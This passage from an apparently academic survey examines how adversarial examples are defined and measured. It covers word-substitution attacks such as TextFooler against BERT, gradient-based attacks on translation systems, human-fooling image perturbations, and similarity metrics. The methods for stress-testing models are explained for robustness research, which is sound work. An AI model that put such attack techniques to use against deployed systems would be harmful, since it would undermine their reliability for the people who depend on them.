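Kamberov shows that a classifier's robustness and accuracy can improve together, although researchers often find that making a classifier more robust makes it less accurate. He assumes that the correct labelling is itself robust and that every set d(x) has a positive probability. Let K be the largest ratio between the probability of a class and that of a set d(x) inside it. If the classifier's accuracy on every class exceeds 1 − 1/K, the errors in a class are too rare to fill any set d(x). Each misclassified input then has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger, so it is an adversarial Doppelgänger. Fixing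 errors is therefore the only way to remove adversarial Doppelgängers.

If each class has a probability of 50% and each set d(x) has a probability of at least 1%, then K is at most 50, and the result applies to classifiers that get more than 98% of every class right. For photographs, the set of images that a person can't tell from a given one is surely a tiny part of its class, so K would be enormous and the result would cover only classifiers that are almost perfect.

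In between, accuracy and robustness can move in opposite directions. In one of Kamberov's examples, the input is a number from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1/2, and the correct label is its sign, with zero counted as positive. People can't tell two numbers of the same sign apart if they differ by less than a factor of 1 + k. The classifier puts its boundary at a positive number instead of zero, and training lowers it. The table gives the results for k = 0.1. Its last column shows the share of inputs that the classifier mislabels even though it labels one of their Doppelgängers correctly.

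| Boundary | Accuracy | Wrong, with a correctly labelled Doppelgänger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 0.74 | 65% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.5% |

Moving the boundary from 2 to 0.74 makes the classifier more accurate and also creates more adversarial Doppelgängers. After that, both figures improve.

### Similarity in one direction

Indiscriminability is symmetric by definition, but judgements of similarity may depend on the order in which two things are compared. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. He and Itamar Gati also tested 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other, and again found that people rated similarity higher when the less prominent country came first.

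Tversky explained this by counting features. In his model, the similarity of a to b is

θ · (shared features) − α · (features only a has) − β · (features only b has),

where α is larger than β because people attend more to the thing they are asked about. Suppose a little-known country and a famous one share 4 features, the first has 3 of its own and the second has 8. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the little-known country's similarity to the famous one is 4 − 1.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. In the other direction it is 4 − 4 − 0.6 = −0.6. No metric can reproduce this, whatever the threshold, because the two directions give different numbers.

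Later researchers questioned whether the underlying similarity is asymmetric. They argued that people prefer to compare in one direction because it is more informative, as when they compare something unfamiliar to something well known. Even in Tversky's model, the asymmetry disappears if the two things are equally prominent or the question has no direction. "Are these two images the same?" has no direction, so the order probably matters little for invisible changes to photographs. It could matter more for a rewritten text, where "does the new version resemble the original?" and the reverse question may get different answers.

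### Adversarial changes that sway people

Using people as the standard assumes that the attack doesn't affect them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Viewers saw each image for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so the researchers attacked ten networks at once and hoped that the changes would also affect people. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of 255 levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the changes were visible.

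Viewers also saw control images carrying an upside-down version of the same change, which hardly affected networks. Most people were less accurate on the attacked images than on these controls: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither answer on offer was correct. For example, viewers had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane with a slightly larger change, designed to make networks classify it as a dog. In all three groups, people chose the attacker's target more than half the time, whereas mere damage to the image would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

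In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a brief-viewing experiment with the same numbers of people and apparently the same data. They estimate that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. They then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat.

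| Difference between the two versions | People | Choices in the predicted direction, above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Altered to look more, or less, like its true class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Altered toward another class, or the same change mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered toward one wrong class, or toward another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average. The effect is small, and it grew with the size of the change. Earlier, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance under tighter controls, and attributed much of it to educated guesses from features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues' effect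 is hard to dismiss as guesswork because both versions in each pair came from the same photograph, and an obvious feature of that photograph could not favour either one.

A bias of a few points falls well short of the general definition of an adversarial example. If the model f is a person and the output is a label, the label has to change, and people in the side-by-side tests never had to say what the photograph showed. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) applies the definition used for networks to people and calls it "exceedingly unlikely" that proper adversarial examples for humans exist. It gives the example of a picture of bananas, which no tiny change could make people classify as a crocodile. The experiments are compatible with this, since they found either small biases or errors under large changes and hurried viewing.

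What a person sees depends on the viewing conditions. A study that uses people to measure input similarity therefore has to fix how long they look, whether they see both images at once and what they are asked. Otherwise, its neighbourhoods will differ from those of other studies. When people serve as the oracle, the correct answer is whatever they say, so no change can fool them. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the hurried viewer as the model and the unhurried viewer as the oracle.

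Human judgment can serve as the measure only if the changes don't affect unhurried viewers. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the large adversarial changes and 8.9% with the control, perhaps because the changes hid parts of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues concede that trying to fool unhurried people will require a better source of correct answers than people looking at the image. For an ordinary photograph, a record of what was photographed would be enough.

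## Text compared by cosine similarity of embeddings

An Lp norm measures changes to a list of numbers, but a text is a list of words. Numbering the words in a dictionary doesn't solve this, because neighbouring numbers might belong to unrelated words, such as "cheap" and "cheddar", and a word can't be changed by a small fraction. An attacker also can't hide a change by making tiny adjustments throughout the text, as with the pixels of a photograph. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers can see every change to a text, and that replacing one word can drastically alter its meaning.

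An alternative is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It satisfies all four metric axioms and suits attacks that misspell words in ways a reader can correct, but it measures similarity of meaning poorly. "The soup is now hot" is one character away from "The soup is not hot", and much further from "The broth has warmed up".

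Researchers compare meanings using embeddings, the vectors that a trained model assigns to words or sentences. The input measure d_X is then the distance between two vectors, usually calculated from the angle between them.

### Cosine dissimilarity and the metric axioms

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where θ is the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine dissimilarity is 1 − cos θ, which runs from 0 to 2.

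This dissimilarity is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero between any vector and itself, except for the zero vector, which has no direction. It is also zero between (1, 2) and (3, 6), which differ only in length. Schubert (2021) explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* why this is often useful for text. If a vector counts the words in a document, repeating the document three times triples the vector but adds almost no information.

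Different texts can also share the same vector. If a program embeds a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have a dissimilarity of zero.

Cosine dissimilarity, 1 − cos θ, also violates the triangle inequality. For unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the dissimilarity between neighbours is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, but between the outer two it is 1, which is more than the sum of 0.586. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) shows that the problem is general. For small angles, 1 − cos θ grows roughly with the square of θ, so it violates the inequality for the same reason squared distance does.

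For unit vectors, the link to squared distance is exact:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos θ.

Cosine dissimilarity is therefore half the squared Euclidean distance, and 1 − cos θ ≤ ε exactly when ‖u − v‖ ≤ √(2ε). Every cosine threshold thus selects the same neighbours as a threshold on Euclidean distance, which is a metric. Schubert also mentions using the angle itself, which satisfies the triangle inequality here because 45° + 45° = 90°. Each row of the table describes one neighbourhood in four ways.

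| Cosine similarity at least | Cosine dissimilarity at most | Euclidean distance at most | Angle at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.775 | 45.6° |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 29.0° |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.447 | 25.8° |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 11.5° |

Euclidean distance and angle are metrics on unit vectors, but only pseudometrics on texts.

The choice among the three matters when a program combines dissimilarities. Schubert is interested in fast search, where a program uses the triangle inequality to skip candidates without measuring them. Suppose the program is searching for every vector within 0.5 of x, which lies at 0 degrees, and has already computed that z, at 90 degrees, has dissimilarity 1 from x and 0.293 from y. The triangle inequality would put y at least 1 − 0.293 = 0.707 from x, so the program would skip it. But y may be at 45 degrees, only 0.293 from x, in which case the program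 would miss a real neighbour. With angles, the same reasoning correctly puts y at least 45 degrees from x.

### Why antonyms have similar vectors

Programs usually learn word vectors from the contexts in which words appear. This gives "pricey" and "costly" similar vectors, but also does so for many antonyms, since people write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants in much the same way. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, and two of them are "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The first neighbour it lists for "east" is "west".

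Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties. With d for cosine dissimilarity, these are:

- for each pair of known antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which is positive until the vectors are at right angles or further apart;
- for each pair of known synonyms, d itself;
- for each pair of words that started out close together, any increase in d.

After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Mrkšić and colleagues also compared the vectors with SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. Counter-fitting raised the GloVe vectors' rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with an average of 0.78 for individual annotators.

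Some errors remained even in a stronger set of vectors, which gave "dinner" and "breakfast" a far higher similarity score than people did. The method also needs long lists of synonyms and antonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs for about 76,000 English words. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of Turkish synonyms, reports that existing Turkish resources cover too few of the language's many word forms.

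### Definitions by word substitution

Two well-known attacks replace individual words with neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. One is by Alzantot and colleagues. The other, TextFooler, comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* Their definitions share a general form. Let x consist of the words w₁, …, wₙ and x′ of w₁′, …, wₙ′, let e(w) be the vector for a word, and let s(x) be the vector for a whole sentence. Then x′ counts as similar to x if

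- cos(e(wᵢ), e(wᵢ′)) ≥ a for every replaced word,
- cos(s(x), s(x′)) ≥ b, and
- x′ passes a check on grammar.

If the model also gives x′ a different label, x′ is adversarial for x. The two attacks fill in the conditions differently.

| Condition | Alzantot and colleagues | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Euclidean distance at most 0.5, 8 nearest words | cosine at least 0.7, 50 nearest words |
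| Sentence vectors | no condition | cosine above a preset threshold |
| Grammar and fit | among the 4 candidates that a language model finds likeliest in context | same part of speech |
| Share of words replaced | at most 20% or 25%, depending on the task | no stated limit |

Several conditions still fit the two-measure definition, because we can combine them into one d_X. We divide each cosine dissimilarity by its limit, 1 − a or 1 − b, take the largest result, and set ε to 1. If x′ fails the grammar check or has a different number of words from x, d_X is infinite. Every text that passes the check has dissimilarity zero from itself, as the definition requires. d_X isn't symmetric, because the check applies only to x′, so an attacker may correct a grammar mistake but not introduce one.

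The thresholds are easy to misreport. Alzantot and colleagues' Euclidean limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 for unit vectors. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports it as 0.75, which would be right if 0.5 were a limit on the squared distance. It also gives TextFooler's word threshold as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give 0.7.

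Jin and colleagues describe the sentence condition as a comparison with the original sentence, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the one before it. With a threshold of 0.9, each replacement can turn the embedding by up to 25.8 degrees. Three replacements can turn it by 77.5 degrees, which lowers the cosine with the original to 0.22. Adding three dissimilarities of 0.1 would wrongly put the minimum cosine at 0.7, because cosine dissimilarity violates the triangle inequality.

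### A worked sentence

Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The lead actor is bright in every scene" as positive, and an attacker is allowed to replace "bright". The cosine similarity threshold is 0.7 for words and 0.9 for sentences. The scores and labels below are invented.

| Replacement | Word cosine | Sentence cosine | Grammar | Model's label | Adversarial under the definition? | Reader's label |
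|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.84 | 0.97 | correct | negative | yes | positive |
| dull | 0.72 | 0.94 | correct | negative | yes | negative |
| shiny | 0.76 | 0.85 | correct | negative | no | unclear |
| brightly | 0.81 | 0.96 | wrong | negative | no | positive |
| superb | 0.55 | 0.96 | correct | negative | no | positive |

The classifier makes a real mistake on "brilliant". "Dull" meets the same conditions, but label preservation fails, so the classifier is right to change its answer. The definition also misses the classifier's real mistake on "superb". No word threshold would fix both errors, because the antonym "dull" has a higher cosine than the synonym "superb".

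Cosine similarity is also symmetric, while some tasks depend on the direction of the change. In entailment, for example, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues give the example of a kid in a red hat who is running. It follows that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running". If the first sentence had been about a girl, replacing "girl" with "kid" in the second would not have changed the answer. An input measure for entailment might therefore reasonably treat a change to a broader word as smaller than a change to a narrower one.

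### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Both groups of attackers asked people to check their examples. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how similar the original and altered reviews were, giving an average of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Jin and colleagues had two judges assess 100 altered sentences from film reviews. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity score was 0.91 out of 1.

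Morris and colleagues doubted the questions about similarity, because people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words. They instead asked online workers how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the changes "preserve the original meaning". Ten people rated each pair, with 100 pairs for each combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues proposed requiring an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70.

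In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the other attack's. People shown a mix of original and altered sentences correctly identified 69.2% of them as original or altered, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

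Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set new thresholds. People rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and based on these ratings the new threshold for word embeddings was a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. For sentences, they generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They measured sentence similarity with a different encoder from TextFooler's, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with the original attack's threshold. They also required examples to pass the grammar checker.

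The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT, a language model from 2018. The last two columns show the stricter attack with one of its thresholds removed.

| Texts | Meaning rating, original / strict | Success, original | Success, strict | Strict without word threshold | Strict without sentence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
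| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |

On two entailment datasets, the attack success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% on one and 14.8% on the other. People also found the stricter attack's examples harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time.

The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the IMDB reviews, even though the sentence cosine still had to be at least 0.98. These reviews average 215 words, so replacing a few probably changes the vector for the whole text very little. The 0.98 threshold restricted the attack more on single sentences, which average 20 words. TextFooler reduces this dependence on length by comparing only a 15-word window around each replacement, according to *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris,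 2020).

Some of the examples that the stricter attack no longer found may have been valid. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's label for the sentence switched from negative to positive. Most readers would probably call this a real mistake, but the stricter attack found no adversarial example for that sentence. The low success rates also don't prove that BERT is robust, since these attacks only swap single words and search only some of the possible combinations. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would fare against full paraphrases that keep the meaning.

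Their pass mark is also stricter than label preservation requires. Changing "a moving war film" to "a moving love story" alters the meaning but not the sentiment, so a sentiment classifier that switches its answer has still made a mistake. This may explain why Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on labels while people in the later study were unsure about meaning. Preserving the meaning doesn't always preserve the label, either. Morris and colleagues note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

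But *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation of several attacks, found that the altered texts often failed to preserve the original label and sounded unnatural. So high agreement in one small test doesn't show that word-substitution attacks preserve labels in general.

A comparison between attacks also depends on the definition. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for their attack, TextFooler, than Alzantot and colleagues had for theirs, which could have come from a better search or a larger neighbourhood. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same conditions. With the strict thresholds, Alzantot and colleagues' search succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences and TextFooler's on 10.6%. Alzantot and colleagues' search also succeeded more often with the looser thresholds, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from its looser conditions. Under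 the strict thresholds, however, TextFooler's search needed only about 27 queries to the model per sentence, compared with about 4,400 for the other search.

### Second-order adversarial examples

When a trained model measures similarity, a successful attack may result from an error in either the classifier or the similarity model. Morris calls an altered text a first-order adversarial example if the similarity model correctly classifies its meaning as preserved but the classifier mislabels it. The text is a second-order adversarial example if the similarity model incorrectly classifies its meaning as preserved, regardless of the classifier's output.

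In one of his examples, the premise is that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and an entailment model correctly classifies "Two men are sitting down" as following from it. When the conclusion is changed to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly classifies it as a contradiction, but the sentence encoder still rates the two conclusions as similar. As with image-similarity networks, the error is in the similarity measure, but a word-substitution attack would record it as a failure of the entailment model.

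To compare similarity models, Morris runs two attacks at each threshold. The first replaces words with synonyms to try to change the classifier's label. The second targets the similarity model by replacing at least three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. Both use a language model to reject replacements that are unlikely in context. The constraint robustness curve plots the success rate of the first attack against that of the second as the threshold falls.

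| Similarity threshold | Antonym attack succeeds | Synonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 60% |
| 0 | 30% | 70% |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.15. Morris divides this by the product of the two highest success rates, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which gives a score of 0.71. A similarity model scores close to 1 if lowering the threshold lets in nearly all the synonym examples before any antonym examples, and close to 0 if the antonyms come first. The score covers all thresholds, so it can fairly compare models whose similarity scores have different scales.

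Morris tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, and BERTScore, which compares the vectors of individual words in context. He used three datasets with three classifiers each, and 100 texts per attack. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored higher in all nine cases, though by only 0.001 in one. Its scores ranged from 0.383 to 0.730, and BERTScore's from 0.290 to 0.590. The result surprised him because BERTScore had done better on a dataset of deliberately misleading paraphrases.

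At any given threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples for text are first-order, but the comparison is weak evidence. The antonym attack has to replace at least three words, and many words have no antonym. No one checked whether the synonym examples kept their meaning, so some of them may be second-order too. Replacing several words with antonyms also doesn't always reverse the meaning. In another of his examples, "please those who love" becomes "displease those who hate", and the two changes partly cancel out.

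He also says the earlier evaluation found that people judged the meaning to be preserved about 65% of the time. That evaluation reported average ratings, not the share of examples that kept their meaning. The 65% figure may come from TextFooler's average rating of 3.28, which is 66% of the maximum of 5.

### Doubts about cosine similarity itself

Even without an attacker, the cosine of two learned vectors may not reflect similarity. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommendation models that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, such as a film. The models predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Under one common training method, the data determine these dot products but not the scale of each coordinate.

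Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all predictions stay the same, but the two films are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If we triple the second coordinate instead, with the matching change for users, the cosine is −0.8. The model fits the data equally well in all three cases, so we can't use the data to choose between these cosines.

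Steck and colleagues show that, in one version of the model, a permissible scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, three reasonable scalings produced very different patterns of similarity. Another common training method fixes the scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best guide to meaning.

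Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. They suggest training a model directly on cosine similarity as one remedy. Counter-fitting does this for word vectors, since all three of its penalties use cosine dissimilarity. The sentence encoder that Morris and colleagues used had also been fine-tuned to judge similarity. The criticism therefore applies more clearly to vectors trained for another purpose than to those used in these attacks.

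Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. An attack that used these vectors with a single similarity threshold would therefore reject more good replacements for common words than for rare ones.

Some encoders place all their vectors in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if every vector has a first coordinate near 10, only the second coordinate distinguishes texts, and these two have opposite values there. Morris and colleagues' threshold of 0.98 could therefore be strict for their encoder and admit almost any text for another. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether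 cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder.

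## Outputs that can be partly wrong

In most of the earlier cases, the model outputs a single label, so d_Y only has to indicate whether that label changed. For translation, a small edit to a sentence often changes a word or two of the output, and a yes-or-no d_Y would treat this the same as a translation that turned into nonsense. Translation therefore needs a graded d_Y. So do probabilities and embeddings, because they change slightly with almost any change to the input.

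### A criterion for translations

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, want an adversarial example for translation to keep the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let s be the similarity of x and x′, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let q be the similarity between the model's original translation and a reference translation, and q′ the similarity between the new translation and the same reference. The relative drop in quality is (q − q′)/q, or zero if the translation got no worse. The attack succeeds if

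s + (q − q′)/q > 1.

If translation quality falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the relative drop is 0.5. Adding a source similarity of 0.9 gives 1.4, so the attack succeeds. If the source similarity were only 0.4, the sum would be 0.9 and the attack would fail, because the attacker changed the sentence more than they damaged the translation.

The drop is relative because some languages are easier to translate than others. One tested model scored 57 out of 100 on unaltered French sentences but only 46 on Czech ones, so losing 10 points is a proportionally larger loss for Czech.

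If we set d_X = 1 − s, where s is the source similarity, and let d_Y be the relative drop, the criterion becomes d_Y > d_X, or equivalently s + d_Y > 1. It has no fixed ε or δ and only requires the adversarial gain, d_Y/d_X, to exceed 1. Some odd cases therefore count as successes. A source similarity of 0.99 and a drop of 0.02 add up to 1.01, although hardly anyone would notice the damage. A similarity of 0.1 and a drop of 0.95 add up to 1.05, although the attacker has practically written a new sentence. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers, and adding them up only when a single figure is necessary. Separate thresholds, such as a similarity of at least 0.8 and a drop of at least 0.3, would exclude both cases.

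Adding the two numbers also makes whether an attack succeeds depend on the scale of the similarity score. With a source similarity s of 0.8 and a drop of 0.25, the sum is 1.05 and the attack succeeds. Squaring every source similarity would keep the ranking of pairs the same, but 0.8 would become 0.64, the sum would fall to 0.89, and the attack would fail. A separate threshold for s avoids this, because squaring the threshold along with the scores keeps the same pairs above it.

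### The reference translation

This d_Y depends on the reference as well as on the two translations. If both translations are equally far from the reference, the drop is zero, even if they have nothing in common. The drop is positive only when quality falls, so going from a quality of 0.6 to 0.3 gives a drop of 0.5, while going from 0.3 to 0.6 gives 0. An improved translation therefore never counts as a failure, although it could under the prediction-change definition.

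The reference is a correct translation of x, not of x′, so the criterion resembles the corrupted-instance definition. Michel and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A correct translation of the second sentence would score badly against the reference for the first. To rule this case out, the source similarity s must be low for these two sentences, so it has to depend on meaning.

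One way to evaluate a translation without a reference translation is to translate the sentence into the other language and back, then compare the result with the original. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (2022) describes a 2021 criterion that does this for both x and x′ and measures the damage as the drop in similarity from x's round trip to that of x′. But a bad round trip may come from an error by the system that translates back, so the paper proposes a test with two kinds of round trip to make sure that the error comes from the model under attack.

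### Automatic scores and human judgement

Michel and colleagues leave the choice of similarity score open. They treat human judgement as the standard and give raters a scale from 0 (the meaning is completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (the meaning is essentially the same and both sentences are well formed). Because human ratings are slow and expensive, they tested three automatic scores as substitutes:

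- BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that two texts share, and penalises short translations.
- METEOR matches single words, and also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem.
- chrF counts shared sequences of characters, so a misspelt word or a different ending still earns partial credit.

People rated 900 pairs of French sentences, each an original and an altered version, and 1,200 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and its reference. Two people rated each pair, and when they disagreed, a third person decided the rating. The table shows how well each score correlated with the ratings.

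| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF came closest in both languages, though its small lead over METEOR in English could be chance. None of the three is a close substitute for a person. On French sentences with swapped letters, the correlation for chrF was only 0.383, compared with about 0.6 when the attack replaced whole words.

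In one of their examples, both similarity scores are misleading. The attacker changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which any French reader would understand. The source similarity was only 0.54, presumably because two misspellings affect a large part of a short sentence. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969" and lost the month, but the relative drop was 0.00. The reference was "This is from July, 1969", which shares the word "is" with the damaged translation. The attack clearly fails under the criterion, but a reader would probably call it a success.

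### Attacks on translation systems

Michel and colleagues used chrF for both similarities in attacks on systems that translate Czech, German and French into English. Each attack replaces three words per sentence, using the gradient to find replacements that make the reference translation less likely. In the first of three versions, the replacement can be any word. In the second, it must be one of the ten words with the nearest embeddings. In the third, it must be a misspelling of the original word that is not in the model's vocabulary, usually made by swapping two neighbouring letters.

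The table shows averages for French and an LSTM, an older network design, that handles text word by word.

| Replacement | Source similarity | Relative drop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Word with a similar embedding | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspelling | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most, but it also damaged the source, so its average sum fell just short of the threshold for success. Michel and colleagues tested twelve combinations of language, network design and method of splitting up the text. The average sum ranged from 1.03 to 1.10 for misspellings, from 0.93 to 1.01 for the unrestricted attack, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for substitutions of words with similar embeddings.

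Using chrF favours misspellings, because swapping two letters leaves most character sequences intact, while a perfect synonym may share none with the original word. Michel and colleagues checked this with METEOR, which for Czech and German scored source sentences with similar words substituted as closer to the originals than misspelt ones. The ranking of the attacks therefore depends partly on the choice of d_X.

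They also trained new French models only on altered sentences, pairing each one with the reference translation of the original. Training on misspellings reduced the average drop under the misspelling attack from 23.6% to 15.7% and hardly affected quality on unaltered text. Training on arbitrary replacements increased the drop to 25.7% and made translations of unaltered text worse. Arbitrary replacements often fail to preserve the label, because they change the sentence's meaning and the old reference is no longer a correct translation. The model then learns from wrong answers.

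### Probabilities

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, a common choice of d_Y is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q over the same classes, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), this gives 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368. In the other order, it gives 0.5 ln(5/9) + 0.5 ln 5 = 0.511. The results differ because the formula weights each logarithm by the first list. If δ = 0.4, which lies between these results, the two orders lead to opposite conclusions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) inverts the ratio inside the logarithm, which would make the divergence negative.

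KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality. The divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) is 1.758, but the two steps through (0.5, 0.5) add up to 0.879.

Total variation distance, ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, is a metric. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two lists give to the same set of classes, so it lies between 0 and 1.

| Original output | New output | Does the top class change? | KL, original first | KL, new first | Total variation |
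|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | becomes a tie | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.40 |
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.51) | yes | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.6, 0.4) | no | 0.459 | 1.175 | 0.39 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | no | infinite | 0.105 | 0.10 |

With the original first and δ = 0.4, the last two rows fail and the second row passes, although the top class changes only in the second row. Whether this is sensible depends on how people use the output. If a program acts only on the top class, only the second row matters, but for a doctor who reads the probabilities, a fall from 99% to 60% could matter more than a switch between two nearly tied classes.

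The value in the last row is infinite because a class with a 10% probability in the original output has probability zero in the new one. Most classifiers never output an exact zero, but a probability of one in a billion still makes the divergence large.

### Randomized classifiers

Some defences add random noise to an image before classifying it, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. Comparing two labels is then unreliable, because they may differ even if nobody changed the image. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, instead compare the distributions from which the labels come. If M(x) is the distribution of labels for x, and D is a divergence or metric, M is robust when

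P[some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has D(M(x′), M(x)) > δ] ≤ γ.

The probability is over inputs x, so γ limits the adversarial risk. An ordinary classifier is the special case in which every distribution puts all its probability on one label. If D is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for different ones, any δ below 1 gives the usual condition that the label must not change.

The new output comes first in this condition. A later paper, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021), puts the original first but also requires the bound to hold for every pair of nearby inputs. The order then makes no difference, even for KL divergence, because each input in a pair serves as the original once.

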